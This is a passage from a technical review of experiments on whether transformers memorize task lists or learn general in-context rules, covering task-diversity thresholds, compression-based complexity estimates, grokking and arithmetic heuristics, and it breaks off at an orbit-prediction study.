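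The second threshold is at about 7,000 chains. Between the two thresholds, the network generalizes at first but drifts back to memorizing with further training. Above the second, it should never drift back. Gibson and colleagues estimated this threshold by measuring how long the return to memorizing took for different numbers of chains and extrapolating to the number at which it would take forever. A separate extrapolation, based on the fraction of chains the network had memorized, gave about 5,000.

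They attribute the second threshold to limited capacity, mainly in the part that turns the internal summary into predictions. In a simplified model of the memorizing circuit, removing one hidden layer from this part lowered the threshold tenfold, while adding a layer to the part that builds the summary made almost no difference. A list of 7,000 chains has 630,000 free probabilities, several times the number of weights in a two-layer transformer of this width with standard proportions. By this count, a shortage of capacity is much more plausible here than in the regression experiment.

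The threshold that Raventós and colleagues found resembles the second of these, because they defined it by whether more training moves the network towards the list. If so, the network may be limited by its ability to use a long list rather than its ability to store one. That would fit the bit count and the finding that, among small networks, larger ones have higher thresholds, but it wouldn't explain why widening the standard network had no effect. Alternatively, these networks might also return to the list after much longer training, in which case the threshold reflects speed.

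### What the number of tasks stands for

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) derives how much data each solution requires. In its model, a topic is a set of probabilities for K words, and a document consists of T words drawn from one of D topics. This is the same as the urn problem of Wurgaft and colleagues. The list stores all D topics. The family formula predicts each word with probability (its count + 1) / (words so far + K), which extends the coin formula to more than two outcomes.

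The theory treats a learner of the formula as fitting a linear map from word counts to predictions, which has K² adjustable numbers. With N training documents, errors in these numbers raise the average loss per word by about K²/(2NT). The formula is worth having once this falls below G, the amount by which it beats uniform guessing. That takes about

K² / (2TG)

documents, and D does not appear in the expression. The list has about DK free numbers, and learning it takes about DK/T documents, so its cost is proportional to the number of topics.

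With a vocabulary of 32 words, 512 topics and documents of 128 words, G is about 0.23 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). The formula becomes worthwhile after about 17 documents and the list after about 128. With ten times as many topics, the list would need about 1,280 documents, while the formula would still need about 17. The formula becomes worthwhile before the list whenever the number of topics is well above K/(2G), which is about 70 in this example.

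Trained transformers followed both scales closely, and Cagnetta and Christensen fitted no parameters to get this match. When the networks began to do well on unseen topics did not depend on the number of training topics. This supports the counting argument's central comparison, between a quantity that grows with the number of hypotheses and one that stays fixed. But the fixed quantity isn't the length of the shortest program. The add-one rule can be written in a few dozen characters, yet learning it takes as much data as learning 1,024 adjustable numbers, because the learner has to pick the rule out from all the linear maps it could have fitted.

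The theory sets no limit on the size of the network, so it always predicts the list once there is enough data. Cagnetta and Christensen also object to calling the list "memorizing", because it stores the topics and not the training documents. Extracting 512 topics from a corpus is itself a kind of generalization, though it doesn't help with a topic outside those 512.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, question whether the list and the formula are separate solutions. They apply *kernel regression*, which fits a weighted sum of fixed features rather than learning new ones, to the regression problem of Raventós and colleagues. As the data grows, kernel regression learns polynomials of increasing degree. It starts with the average of the training tasks, and once it has learned the terms of degree three, its predictions are close to ridge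 regression. Degree three is enough because summing the products of each past input, its output and the new input gives a crude estimate of the new output. Terms of higher degree then move the prediction towards the nearest training task.

On this view, ridge regression is approximately an incomplete version of the list. It depends only on the mean and covariance of the training tasks, but telling individual tasks apart requires finer statistics. Turnbull and Simon tested this on transformers by removing the finer statistics from the training tasks while keeping the number of tasks the same. This substantially delayed memorization. They conclude that what matters is how closely the training tasks resemble a normal distribution, rather than how many there are. A larger random sample usually resembles it more closely, so the effect of this resemblance is easy to confuse with the effect of the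 number of tasks.

This is still a simplicity bias, but simplicity here means low polynomial degree, not a short program. Ridge regression is simple by both measures. An inference rule with a short program but a high polynomial degree would distinguish the two measures, and a kernel machine should be slow to learn it. Transformers may behave differently because they can learn their own features. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* found that training on more tasks narrowed the gap in accuracy between training tasks and new tasks, both for a kernel learner and for a learner that formed its own features. The gap narrowed for the kernel learner because it became less accurate on the training tasks, and for the feature learner mainly because it improved on new ones.

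In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) calculate the entire course of training for a one-layer network with *linear attention*, a simplified form of the transformer's attention. With ten-dimensional inputs and ten tasks, the training error fell almost to zero while the error on new tasks rose. With 100 tasks, both errors fell. Higher-dimensional inputs required more tasks. The gap between the two errors fell sharply as the number of tasks grew. Bai and Huang do not call this a phase transition in the physicist's sense, because the networks and datasets they study are finite.

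The resemblance to the regression experiment is partly superficial. This model has only one training prompt per task, so a network trained on ten tasks fits 110 weights to ten data points, which is ordinary overfitting. Turnbull and Simon point out that linear attention cannot represent the hypothesis list. The model therefore explains how too little data leads to poor in-context learning, but not what determines whether a network learns a list or a formula.

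Training on many tasks also helps little if the tasks are all alike in some respect. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, note that researchers use "task diversity" to mean both the number of tasks and the number of different kinds of task. In their model, the training vectors come from several low-dimensional subspaces, like planes within a larger space. They prove that the best linear-attention network, given long enough contexts, predicts as well as the noise allows for any task in the combined span of these subspaces, including combinations that never occur in training. If the test tasks come from a subspace tilted out of that span by an angle θ, the error rises by q sin²θ, where q is the dimension of the span. With q = 12 and a tilt of 30 degrees, the extra error is 3. A standard transformer showed the same pattern.

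Training tasks can span the task space and still be too few for a network to generalize to new ones. Any eight vectors in general position span the eight-dimensional space, yet the transformer that Raventós and colleagues trained on 32 tasks failed on new ones. The theorem avoids this problem because its training vectors come from continuous distributions, which provide an unlimited number of tasks. A network apparently needs tasks that point in every relevant direction, and enough of them that a general procedure is shorter to describe than a list of the tasks.

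### One family at a time

In all these experiments, the new tasks come from the same family as the training tasks or a similar one. The regression network only has to handle linear functions with a known noise level and a fixed prior, so ridge regression with one built-in constant is enough. When Raventós and colleagues instead drew the hidden vectors from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, a network trained on enough of those tasks learned the best predictor for that prior, but this took a separate training run. A general inference engine would switch priors when given a different one, with no change to its weights.

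Kirsch and colleagues came closest to testing something broader, because their transformer had to learn from datasets unlike the one it trained on. But every dataset was a classification problem with ten labels and inputs of one fixed size, and a single method could handle them all.

Training on several kinds of function at once doesn't show whether a network has learned a general inference procedure either. Kwon and colleagues trained a transformer jointly on three classes of regression function, and its loss fell sooner than when it trained on any one class alone. They attribute such speed-ups to shared structure, which the network learns first and which then helps it learn the rest. A network learning three formulas with some parts in common would speed up in the same way, and a faster fall in training loss doesn't show whether the network could handle a fourth class. A test for a general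 procedure would have to vary the number of *families* in training, then give the network a description of a new family along with the data.

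## Experiments that estimate the complexity of each solution

Varying the number of training tasks changes the length of the hypothesis list, but also how quickly a network can learn the list and how much the network gains by using it. To isolate the effect of description length, researchers have tried to measure the complexity of each solution separately and check whether it predicts which solution a network learns.

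### Compressing the source code of each predictor

Wurgaft and colleagues trained small transformers on the urn and linear regression problems described earlier. They also trained them on a noisy, two-label version of Nguyen and Reddy's classification problem, in which the network copies or recalls an item's label.

| Setting | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor | Match with the networks' outputs |
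|---|---|---|---|
| Urns | Averages over the stored urns | Uses the colour counts in the sequence | Rank correlation 0.97 |
| Linear regression | Averages over the stored vectors | Ridge regression | R² 0.97 |
| Classification | Compares the item with stored labelled items | Compares the item with those in the context | Agreement 0.92 |

The last column gives the accuracy of a mathematical model that predicts the networks' outputs from the loss and complexity of the two predictors. To estimate complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each predictor as a Python program, removed comments and extra spaces, and added any arrays of numbers it needed. They ran four standard compressors on the result and took the smallest file size, in bits, as a rough upper bound on the predictor's Kolmogorov complexity.

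Suppose the balls come in eight colours and training includes 4,096 urns. The memorizing predictor has to store 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 probabilities. At 32 bits each, they take about a million bits, and compression can't save much because the urns are random. The generalizing predictor needs only the add-one rule, however many urns there are. It gives colour k the probability

(n_k + 1) / (n + 8),

where n_k is the number of balls of that colour among the n drawn so far. If three of the first ten balls are red, the next is red with probability 4/18, or about 0.22.

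The researchers trained networks on between 4 and 4,096 tasks and tracked whether each network behaved more like the generalizing predictor or the memorizing predictor. Their measure, the *relative distance*, is 0 when a network behaves exactly like the generalizing predictor and 1 when it behaves exactly like the memorizing one. As in the Markov chain experiments, networks trained on an intermediate number of tasks generalized at first and later drifted towards memorizing, a pattern researchers call *transience*.

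### When memorization takes over

The model treats training as Bayesian inference over the two predictors. The log-odds of memorizing over generalizing are

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β).

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is the generalizing predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorizing predictor's. K_M and K_G are the compressed sizes of the memorizing and generalizing programs. The first term is the evidence for memorizing, which grows during training, and the second is a fixed penalty for the memorizing program's greater complexity. The predicted output is a mixture of the two predictors' outputs, with weight e^η/(1 + e^η) on the memorizing one. The weights are equal at η = 0, and the memorizing predictor's weight is 0.88 at η = 2.

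The exponent α accounts for networks learning less from each step than an ideal Bayesian learner would. With α = 0.5 and γ = 1, 10,000 steps count as 100 and a million count as 1,000. Wurgaft and colleagues derive this scaling from the usual power-law decline of the loss during training. The derivation is loose because it sums the loss remaining above the floor rather than the loss already removed, so the scaling has to be judged by how well it fits.

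Wurgaft and colleagues estimated the three parameters α, β and γ by fitting the model to the networks' outputs. They repeated the fit for 72 combinations of setting, context length, number of dimensions and network width. Each combination comprised 11 training runs, and they held back a fifth of the data points to test the fit. The weight the model gives to the memorizing predictor also correlated with the measured relative distance at 0.98 or more in all three settings, although they had not fitted the model to that measure.

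Memorization takes over when η = 0, which happens at

N* = [ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

With α = 0, this has the same form as the plain crossover between a list and a formula. With α = 0.5, the outer exponent is 2, so doubling the ratio of the complexity gap to the loss gap quadruples the time. Suppose β is 0.5 and doubling the number of urns halves ΔL. The complexity gap then grows by a factor of about 1.4, the ratio by 2.8, and the time by 8. The model therefore predicts that the time to memorization grows faster than the number of tasks, and the urn experiments confirmed this.

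### Does the fit support code length?

The close fit is good evidence that some penalty delays memorization and grows with the number of tasks, but weaker evidence that this penalty is the length of a program.

The usual simplicity prior, 2^(−K), doesn't fit the networks' behavior. When Wurgaft and colleagues fixed β at 1, the model penalized complexity much more heavily than the networks did. For a predictor of a million bits, the usual prior gives a penalty of a million bits, while β = 0.5 reduces it to 1,000. The fitted β also fell exponentially as the researchers widened the networks' feedforward layers, so wider networks memorized more. The length of the shortest Python program for a predictor doesn't depend on the width of any network, so the complexity measure that matters in training must depend partly on the architecture.

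Code length is also hard to distinguish from other quantities in these experiments. Each extra urn adds about the same number of bits, so K_M rises almost linearly with the number of urns. Any other quantity that rises in the same way, such as the number of weights needed to store the list or the time needed to learn it, would fit about as well once raised to a fitted power. The researchers tested their model by removing the fitted parameters, but they kept code length. A sharper test would compare two sets with the same number of tasks but different code lengths, one random and one generated by a short hidden rule.

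The code-length estimate failed in three of the classification conditions. Networks trained on few items strongly favoured memorizing, although the memorizing and generalizing programs had about the same compressed size and similar losses. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalizing program by five in these conditions, and their model then fitted well. They infer that memorizing a few items is much simpler for a transformer than copying a label from the context. This is reasonable, but it means that the length of the source code did not measure how simple each solution was for the network.

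### The code that the estimate leaves out

The compressed files exclude external libraries such as PyTorch, which supplies ready-made mathematical routines. Wurgaft and colleagues reason that all the predictors call the same routines, so including them would add the same large constant to each predictor's compressed size. They acknowledge that some routines may be easier than others for a transformer to carry out.

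Adding the same constant to both sizes leaves the penalty unchanged only if β is 1. Suppose β is 0.5 and the two programs take 1,000,000 and 10,000 bits. The difference between the square roots is 1,000 − 100 = 900. If both programs also include 10 million bits of library code, the difference falls to about 153. Refitting β could restore the penalty's overall size, but not how it grows with the stored numbers. Quadrupling those numbers multiplies the penalty by about 2.1 without the library and about 3.8 with it.

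In regression, the two predictors may also need different routines. Ridge regression has to solve a system of linear equations, while averaging over stored vectors takes only products, sums and exponentials. A short elimination routine might take 300 characters, or 2,400 bits, about as much as nine stored vectors of eight 32-bit numbers. Leaving out the routine's length makes a negligible difference when the list has 4,096 vectors.

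But a transformer has no library to call, so it has to implement any solver in its own weights. If a good approximation takes 100,000 weights at 16 bits each, those alone take 1.6 million bits, more than the million or so needed to store 4,096 vectors. The generalizing predictor would then be longer for every number of tasks in the experiment. The true length may be much shorter, since a network can use the same weights for several jobs and needs only an approximation. Still, the counting argument requires the algorithm to be shorter than the stored answers, and an estimate that leaves out most of the algorithm can't show that this is true for a network.

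### Two candidates chosen in advance

The researchers also supplied both candidate solutions, so the model can estimate which of the two a network resembles but can't be used to identify a third. Neither candidate describes the network early in training, so Wurgaft and colleagues applied the model only after the network's outputs were close to some mixture of the two. They also fit it only to sequences from the training tasks. When the list of tasks is long, the two solutions can give nearly the same predictions on those sequences, so almost any mixture will fit well.

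The Markov chain experiments already require four candidate predictors, because a predictor may or may not store the training chains, and it can use the frequency of either states or transitions. Gibson and colleagues calculated the loss of all four on sequences of 256 states. With few chains, a memorizing predictor that uses only state frequencies has a lower loss than a generalizing one that counts transitions, and with more chains it has a higher loss. Wurgaft and colleagues expect that their model could easily be extended to this case.

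Transience can occur without two competing programs. Turnbull and Simon derive it for kernel regression without fitting anything to the training curves. In an example with 16 tasks in five dimensions, experiments with up to 50,000 samples matched the theory. A gradual move from one predictor to the other is therefore weak evidence that the result of training depends on the relative lengths of two programs.

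### Do networks with many tasks ever drift back?

According to the model, every network should eventually memorize if memorizing gives a lower loss. Raventós and colleagues concluded the opposite for networks above their task threshold. To check whether these networks were undertrained, they extended the training of a small transformer from 500,000 to 2 million steps. Below the threshold, the step at which the network came closest to ridge regression rose in proportion to the number of tasks to the power of 0.47, so quadrupling the tasks roughly doubled it. With more than 2¹⁰ tasks, the networks were still approaching ridge regression when training ended, after the step at which this pattern predicted they would be closest to it.

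Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the comparison should include a network's distance from the memorizing predictor as well as from ridge regression, the generalizing predictor. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks approached both predictors, but approached the memorizing one faster. For example, a network's distance from ridge regression might fall from 10 to 6 while its distance from the memorizing predictor falls from 12 to 5. The network would then be closer to the memorizing predictor, even though it had also moved toward ridge regression. The researchers expect such networks to eventually turn away from ridge regression too, possibly after a very long time.

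The two sets of measurements are compatible, and the disagreement is about what would happen with more training. Some of the new evidence counts against the idea that networks inevitably return to memorizing the list. At a constant learning rate, several of Wurgaft and colleagues' networks levelled off before they fully matched the memorizing predictor. Gradually lowering the learning rate brought some of them closer, but this did not work reliably. In one regression experiment, it worked after a warm-up of 500 steps but not after one of 5,000. In the urn setting, the researchers trained one network on 256 urns for 2 million steps and another on 512 urns for 10 million, and both moved towards memorization more slowly than the model predicted.

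The two groups also use the word "Bayesian" differently. Raventós and colleagues call ridge regression non-Bayesian because it ignores the prior given by the finite set of training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues call a network that uses ridge regression approximately Bayesian, once they account for its bias towards simple predictors and its inefficient learning from data. This difference doesn't affect what either group predicts about longer training.

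### The code length that next-token training minimises

Another approach is to look for the simplicity preference in the training objective. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, show that the usual loss for training in-context learners equals the length of a *prequential code*, which transmits data one item at a time. For each item, a learner fits a model to all the earlier items, then encodes the new one in −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave it.

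For the bag with a fair coin and a biased one, the correct predictions for three heads in a row give heads probabilities of 0.65, 0.68 and 0.72. The code lengths are 0.62, 0.55 and 0.48 bits, 1.65 in total. The two-part code needed 1.97 bits for the same data because it had to specify one coin before encoding the tosses. A prequential code doesn't specify a coin, but its early predictions are poor because it has little data, so the early tosses take more bits. A learner that finds a simple pattern quickly has a shorter code, so training for low next-token loss favors learners that fit simple models to their context.

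To test this, Elmoznino and colleagues trained the same transformer with two different objectives. One network predicted labels for new inputs, as usual, and the other reproduced the label of an input already in its context. The first network did better on new data when the context was short, and the two did equally well when it was long. In a curve-fitting task with 15 examples, the second network fit the noise with polynomials of unnecessarily high degree, while the first stayed closer to the true curve.

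However, the simplicity in this result belongs to the model that the network infers from one dataset, such as the bias of a particular coin, while the description-length argument is about the learner. Elmoznino and colleagues write the full bound as

K(D) ≤ L_preq(D; T) + K(T),

where D is the dataset, L_preq its prequential code length and K(T) the complexity of the learner T. Next-token training minimises only the first term on the right. They argue that training on many datasets stops the learner from memorizing any single one, which is true, but the learner can still store a list of tasks. A list of 4,096 urns has a lower next-token loss on those urns than the general formula does, although it takes about a million more bits to describe. The objective alone therefore favours the list, and any preference for a short learner has to come from the architecture or the optimizer. Elmoznino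 and colleagues suggest a further level of training that would minimise K(T) as well.

The experiments also included cases where a trained learner compressed its data poorly. In a version of the game Mastermind, the learner has to infer a hidden code of eight digits, each from one to six, which allows about 1.7 million codes. With many examples, ordinary gradient descent on a fresh network outperformed the in-context learner, which had only one pass to fit the data. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, did worse than a baseline that used only the label frequencies in its context.

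### Complexity measured in the weights

A measure based on the trained network would avoid the problem of missing library code. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that some description-length objectives for transformers have optimality guarantees similar to those of Kolmogorov complexity. But this existence proof doesn't provide an estimate for a particular network.

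Researchers can estimate a solution's complexity with a measure from *singular learning theory*, which studies models in which many weight settings compute the same function. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) construct a two-part code that gives a function a short description if a large share of the possible weight settings compute it closely enough. If one setting in a thousand does, describing the function takes about 10 bits. As the number of samples n grows, the code has to distinguish finer differences between functions, and the description grows roughly as λ log n, where λ is the *learning coefficient*, a kind of effective number of parameters.

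Urdshals and colleagues then estimated the *local learning coefficient*, a version of λ for individual networks, in Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with higher coefficients were generally harder to compress. When they compressed the models by rounding the weights, the number of bits needed was linearly related to the coefficient over much of training. This is evidence that the coefficient tracks a practical form of description length.

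Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, use the coefficient to explain transience. In their theory, a Bayesian learner chooses between two regions of weight space by comparing

nℓ + λ log n,

where ℓ is the average loss in the region. As with the two-part code, the simpler solution has the lower total at first and the more accurate one has it later. Suppose the list's coefficient is higher than ridge regression's by 100 and its loss is lower by 0.0100. With natural logarithms, the list has the lower total after about 117,000 samples. Halving the loss gap raises this to about 248,000, slightly more than double, whereas in Wurgaft and colleagues' model with α = 0.5 the same change would quadruple the time.

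Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on the eight-dimensional regression problem. Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended up close to the list, those trained on 362 or more ended up close to ridge regression, and those trained on 182 and 256 ended up in between. With 16 to 128 tasks, the networks first approached ridge regression during training and then moved away from it.

For networks that ended up close to the list, the estimated coefficient rose with the number of tasks. It exceeded the value for ridge regression at about the number of tasks where transience first appeared, between 6 and 16. This is the best direct evidence in these experiments for the counting argument's central comparison. The list was simpler than the formula for a few tasks and more complex for a larger number, by a measure that includes whatever the network uses in place of a linear solver.

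However, the coefficient stopped rising above 32 tasks, although a list of 128 vectors contains four times as many numbers as a list of 32. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks may have only partly approximated the list. They also couldn't measure the list's complexity at 362 or more tasks, where it matters most, because no network learned the list with that many tasks. The coefficient depends on the architecture and applies only to a trained network.

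The theory of Carroll and colleagues, like that of Wurgaft and colleagues, predicts that networks always switch from ridge regression to the list eventually, but the networks trained on many tasks never did. Carroll and colleagues consider whether the cause could be limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to keep learning, or a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference, but they leave the question open.

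### Parameter norm and grokking

In *grokking*, a network first memorizes its training examples and much later starts to give correct answers on new ones. This reverses the order seen in transience. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes grokking to the size of the weights. In its main task, a network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. The network trains on some of the 113² = 12,769 possible questions.

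The network can store the answers in a table or learn an algorithm that works for every pair, and either gives perfect training accuracy. Varma and colleagues call a solution more *efficient* if it gives equally confident answers with a smaller *parameter norm* (the length of the weight vector). Weight decay favours efficient solutions. The table should become less efficient as the dataset grows, because it has to change with nearly every new example, while the algorithm should not. The two are equally efficient at the *critical dataset size*. Grokking occurs above this size if the network learns the table quickly and the algorithm slowly.

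This is the counting argument with the norm of the weights in place of bits. Varma and colleagues tested it by training some networks on random labels, which can only be memorized, and others on datasets large enough to produce the general algorithm. To reach a given level of confidence, the memorizing networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while the generalizing networks did not. Results varied widely between random starting points, and the most efficient memorizing networks could reach the same confidence with smaller weights than generalizing ones.

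The theory also predicted two phenomena that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had reported before. In *ungrokking*, a network that has learned the algorithm continues training on a small part of its original data. Once the remaining dataset is well below the critical size, accuracy on the other questions falls almost to zero. In *semi-grokking*, a network trained on a dataset near the critical size improves late in training but only partway, because the two solutions are about equally efficient. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six clearly showed semi-grokking, including one that reached 83 per cent accuracy on new questions.

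These successful predictions make the explanation more convincing than a fit to known results would. But norm is not description length, and grokking also occurs without weight decay, although more slowly. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar bias in those cases. Their explanation also assumes that there are no solutions between the table and the algorithm, which they don't expect to be true of realistic tasks with many partial solutions.

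The theory seems to conflict with the regression experiments on the effect of weight decay. Varma and colleagues predict that the critical dataset size doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as there is some. Their ungrokking experiments confirmed this, with almost identical accuracy curves for different strengths. But in the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, stronger weight decay lowered the task threshold.

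A likely reason for the difference is that the two solutions fit the training data equally well in modular addition but not in regression. Let w be the strength of weight decay, R a solution's squared norm divided by two, and ℓ its training loss. The general solution has the lower total if

w(R_mem − R_gen) > ℓ_gen − ℓ_mem.

In modular addition, the right-hand side is close to zero when the two solutions are equally confident, so the sign of R_mem − R_gen determines which one is favored, whatever the value of w. In regression, the list has the lower loss, so the formula is favored only if its norm is small enough to offset the difference. Doubling w halves the required difference in norm. If the actual difference in norm grows with the number of tasks, stronger weight decay lowers the number of tasks needed to favor the formula.

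Varma and colleagues cite a related finding that in-context learning faded during long training without weight decay but remained strong with it. They attribute this to the general solution being more efficient. Extending this explanation to regression assumes that the list has a larger weight norm than ridge regression, and that the gap widens as tasks are added. Researchers could check both assumptions by comparing the weight norms of networks that have converged to each solution.

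## Experiments on whether networks learn one rule or many special cases

Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking assumes that a network either stores its answers or runs a general algorithm. A network could also learn a patchwork of partial rules, as critics of the compression argument expect. Unlike a table of stored answers, a patchwork can handle inputs that never occurred in training, but no single rule in it covers every case.

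A table of the sums of all ordered pairs of whole numbers that add up to at most 1,000 has 501,501 entries, so at 10 bits per answer it takes about 5 million bits. A program for column addition might take 2,000 bits. A third option is a collection of partial rules, such as "if both numbers are in the seventies, the sum is between 140 and 158" and "if both numbers are odd, the sum is even". If each rule takes 50 bits and 3,000 of them are enough to single out the right answer for every pair, the collection takes 150,000 bits, far less than the table and far more than the program.

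However, a patchwork of special cases that makes mistakes can be shorter to describe than the true rule. If it makes those mistakes only on inputs that never occur in training, a preference for short descriptions favours the patchwork.

Most of the experiments so far compared two candidates, and such a comparison can easily miss a patchwork of partial rules. A table fails on new inputs and the algorithm succeeds, but a patchwork succeeds wherever its rules apply, which may be nearly everywhere if the test inputs resemble the training inputs. On Wurgaft and colleagues' relative distance, a patchwork would score between 0 and 1, but a network that averaged the outputs of a list and a formula would get the same score. To detect a patchwork, researchers have to test inputs on which the partial rules fail, or examine the network's internals.

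### Modular arithmetic

*Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) uses a problem in which one can work out exactly which inputs a partial rule gets right. All numbers are whole numbers from 0 to 28. Each task is defined by two hidden numbers, a and b, so there are 29² = 841 tasks. The network reads example inputs (x, y), each with its answer, which is the remainder when ax + by is divided by 29. It must then answer a new input.

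The true rule is to write the new input as a sum of multiples of earlier inputs, then add the same multiples of their answers. If (1, 0) gives 5 and (0, 1) gives 7, then (2, 3) gives 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 = 31, which is 2 modulo 29. He et al. call this *modular regression*. The rule fits in a few lines of code and works for every input after two examples, unless one example's input is a multiple of the other's.

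*Ratio matching* is a partial rule that works only if the new input is a multiple of a single earlier one. If (1, 2) gives 19, then (2, 4) gives 38, which wraps around to 9. One example covers about a thirtieth of the possible inputs, and 31 random examples cover only about 65 per cent.

The researchers trained transformers on some of the 841 tasks and tested them on the rest. A six-layer network solved unseen tasks once it had trained on at least 256. To find out which rule smaller networks used, the researchers kept the examples fixed, tested every possible input, and checked which correct answers ratio matching could have produced. After one example, networks with two and four layers were right only where ratio matching applies. Bayes' rule can do no better, because the 29 tasks still possible all disagree about every input where ratio matching doesn't apply. Given about ten examples,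 the four-layer network combined them and was right on almost every input, while the two-layer network still relied on ratio matching.

The two-layer network thus responds to evidence without having a coherent posterior. Anyone certain of the answers to two inputs that aren't multiples of each other can work out a and b, and therefore every other answer. The network gets many such pairs right but still gets other inputs wrong.

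He et al. attribute this to the two-layer network's limited capacity. It had learned to multiply but was poor at adding, which modular regression also requires. But the four-layer network has twice as many layers and about twice as many weights, so the comparison doesn't show whether the smaller one had too few weights or too few layers. Testing a wider two-layer network would help separate these explanations.

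Success also depended on how the researchers arranged the data. Every batch contained all the training tasks in equal numbers, with the same inputs for each. When they sampled batches independently, the networks could not learn any tasks. The order of the training data doesn't change the length of either solution, so this was a failure in the search for a solution.

A follow-up paper, *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (Qchohi and Rossi, 2026), supports the threshold but suggests that the general solution is fragile. Six-layer networks trained on 256 or 512 tasks solved unseen tasks when the test inputs were familiar. When both the task and the inputs were new, the networks succeeded only at the highest task counts and with a carefully tuned share of inputs used in training.

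### Grammar or a shortcut

Two short rules for forming English questions can fit the same data. One moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main clause's auxiliary. Both move "does" in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait". But in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a clause interrupts the main one, and the first-auxiliary rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The main-clause rule is correct but slightly longer, since it has to skip the interrupting clause.

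In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers on questions that fit both rules, then tested them on sentences where the rules disagree. A model that follows the correct rule scores 100 per cent on this test, and one that follows the shortcut scores zero. They repeated each experiment from 50 random starting points, and every run scored perfectly on sentences like those in training.

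The result depended on other sentences in the training data, which the network only had to copy. None of the 50 runs learned the correct rule when no copied sentence contained an interrupting clause, but the networks strongly favoured the correct rule when all of them did. Qin and colleagues then varied the number of distinct structures among the copied sentences, keeping the number of sentences at 50,000.

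| Distinct structures | Result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Training is stable, but the correct rule works only on familiar structures |
| 5 to 20 | Test accuracy swings during training and differs between runs |
| 50 or more | Training reliably settles on the correct rule |

With fewer than five structures, the network applies the correct rule to some structures and not to others. Qin and colleagues call this memorization, but it is closer to a patchwork. Every condition had 50,000 sentences to copy, yet the network learned a general rule only when they covered enough structures. The number of datasets in the counting argument should therefore be the number of structurally different cases.

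Networks trained on diverse data learned a general rule, but not always the correct one. When 99 per cent of the copied sentences had no interrupting clause, greater variety in the remaining 1 per cent made the networks learn the shortcut.

Training sometimes favours the correct rule for forming questions even though the shortcut is shorter. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) explain this by arguing that the relevant description covers the whole text, because a language model has to predict every word. A grammar of nested phrases can describe complete sentences more briefly than one that works from word to word. They compared the posterior probabilities of the two kinds of grammar, using a prior that favours simple grammars. Transformers tended to learn the correct rule when the nested grammar was more probable, and failed to learn it in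 a case where the word-by-word grammar was more probable. This supports the description-length argument, although it is a correlation across a few small datasets.

Ahuja and colleagues also found both rules inside a single network. Partway through training, one network scored 30 per cent on the sentences where the rules disagree. Removing some of its attention heads (the parts that move information between positions) raised its score to 100 per cent, while removing a different set lowered it to zero. The researchers found neither rule when they applied the same procedure to untrained networks. In the original experiment, the subnetworks for both rules persisted throughout training. When the researchers supplemented the original 100,000 examples with 10,000 that fit only the correct rule, they could no longer find the subnetwork for the incorrect one.

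### Arithmetic in language models

Researchers still disagree about how language models add numbers. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes the process as noisy rounding of a continuous quantity that represents the carry. If so, a mistake could come from noise near a rounding boundary rather than from a missing rule. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) argues that models use heuristics on a related task, but notes that exact computation may coexist with them in the same model.

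The most detailed evidence for many special cases comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which tested four language models released between 2021 and 2024 on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where later layers produce the answer. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, about 200 units per layer were enough to account for nearly all of the performance.

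Most of these units respond to simple patterns. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes answers in that range more likely. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important units for each operation to patterns of this kind. To test whether the patterns matter, they switched off all the units for one pattern at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, on prompts that fit the pattern, and by less on other prompts. Switching off units for the patterns each prompt fits reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of units for unrelated patterns.

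A shortage of relevant units didn't cause the models' errors. Prompts that Llama answered wrongly had more of these units than prompts it answered correctly, but their total support for the right answer was slightly lower.

These experiments make a table very unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against an algorithm. One group of units could identify the last digit of the answer while another identifies its approximate size. Each unit would look like a heuristic, but together they could give the exact sum for every pair. The models also had little opportunity to use column addition, because Llama 3 reads each number up to 1,000 as a single token rather than as separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

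### Orbits and Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, chose a problem whose true rule can be written in one line. The gravitational force between a planet and its star is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

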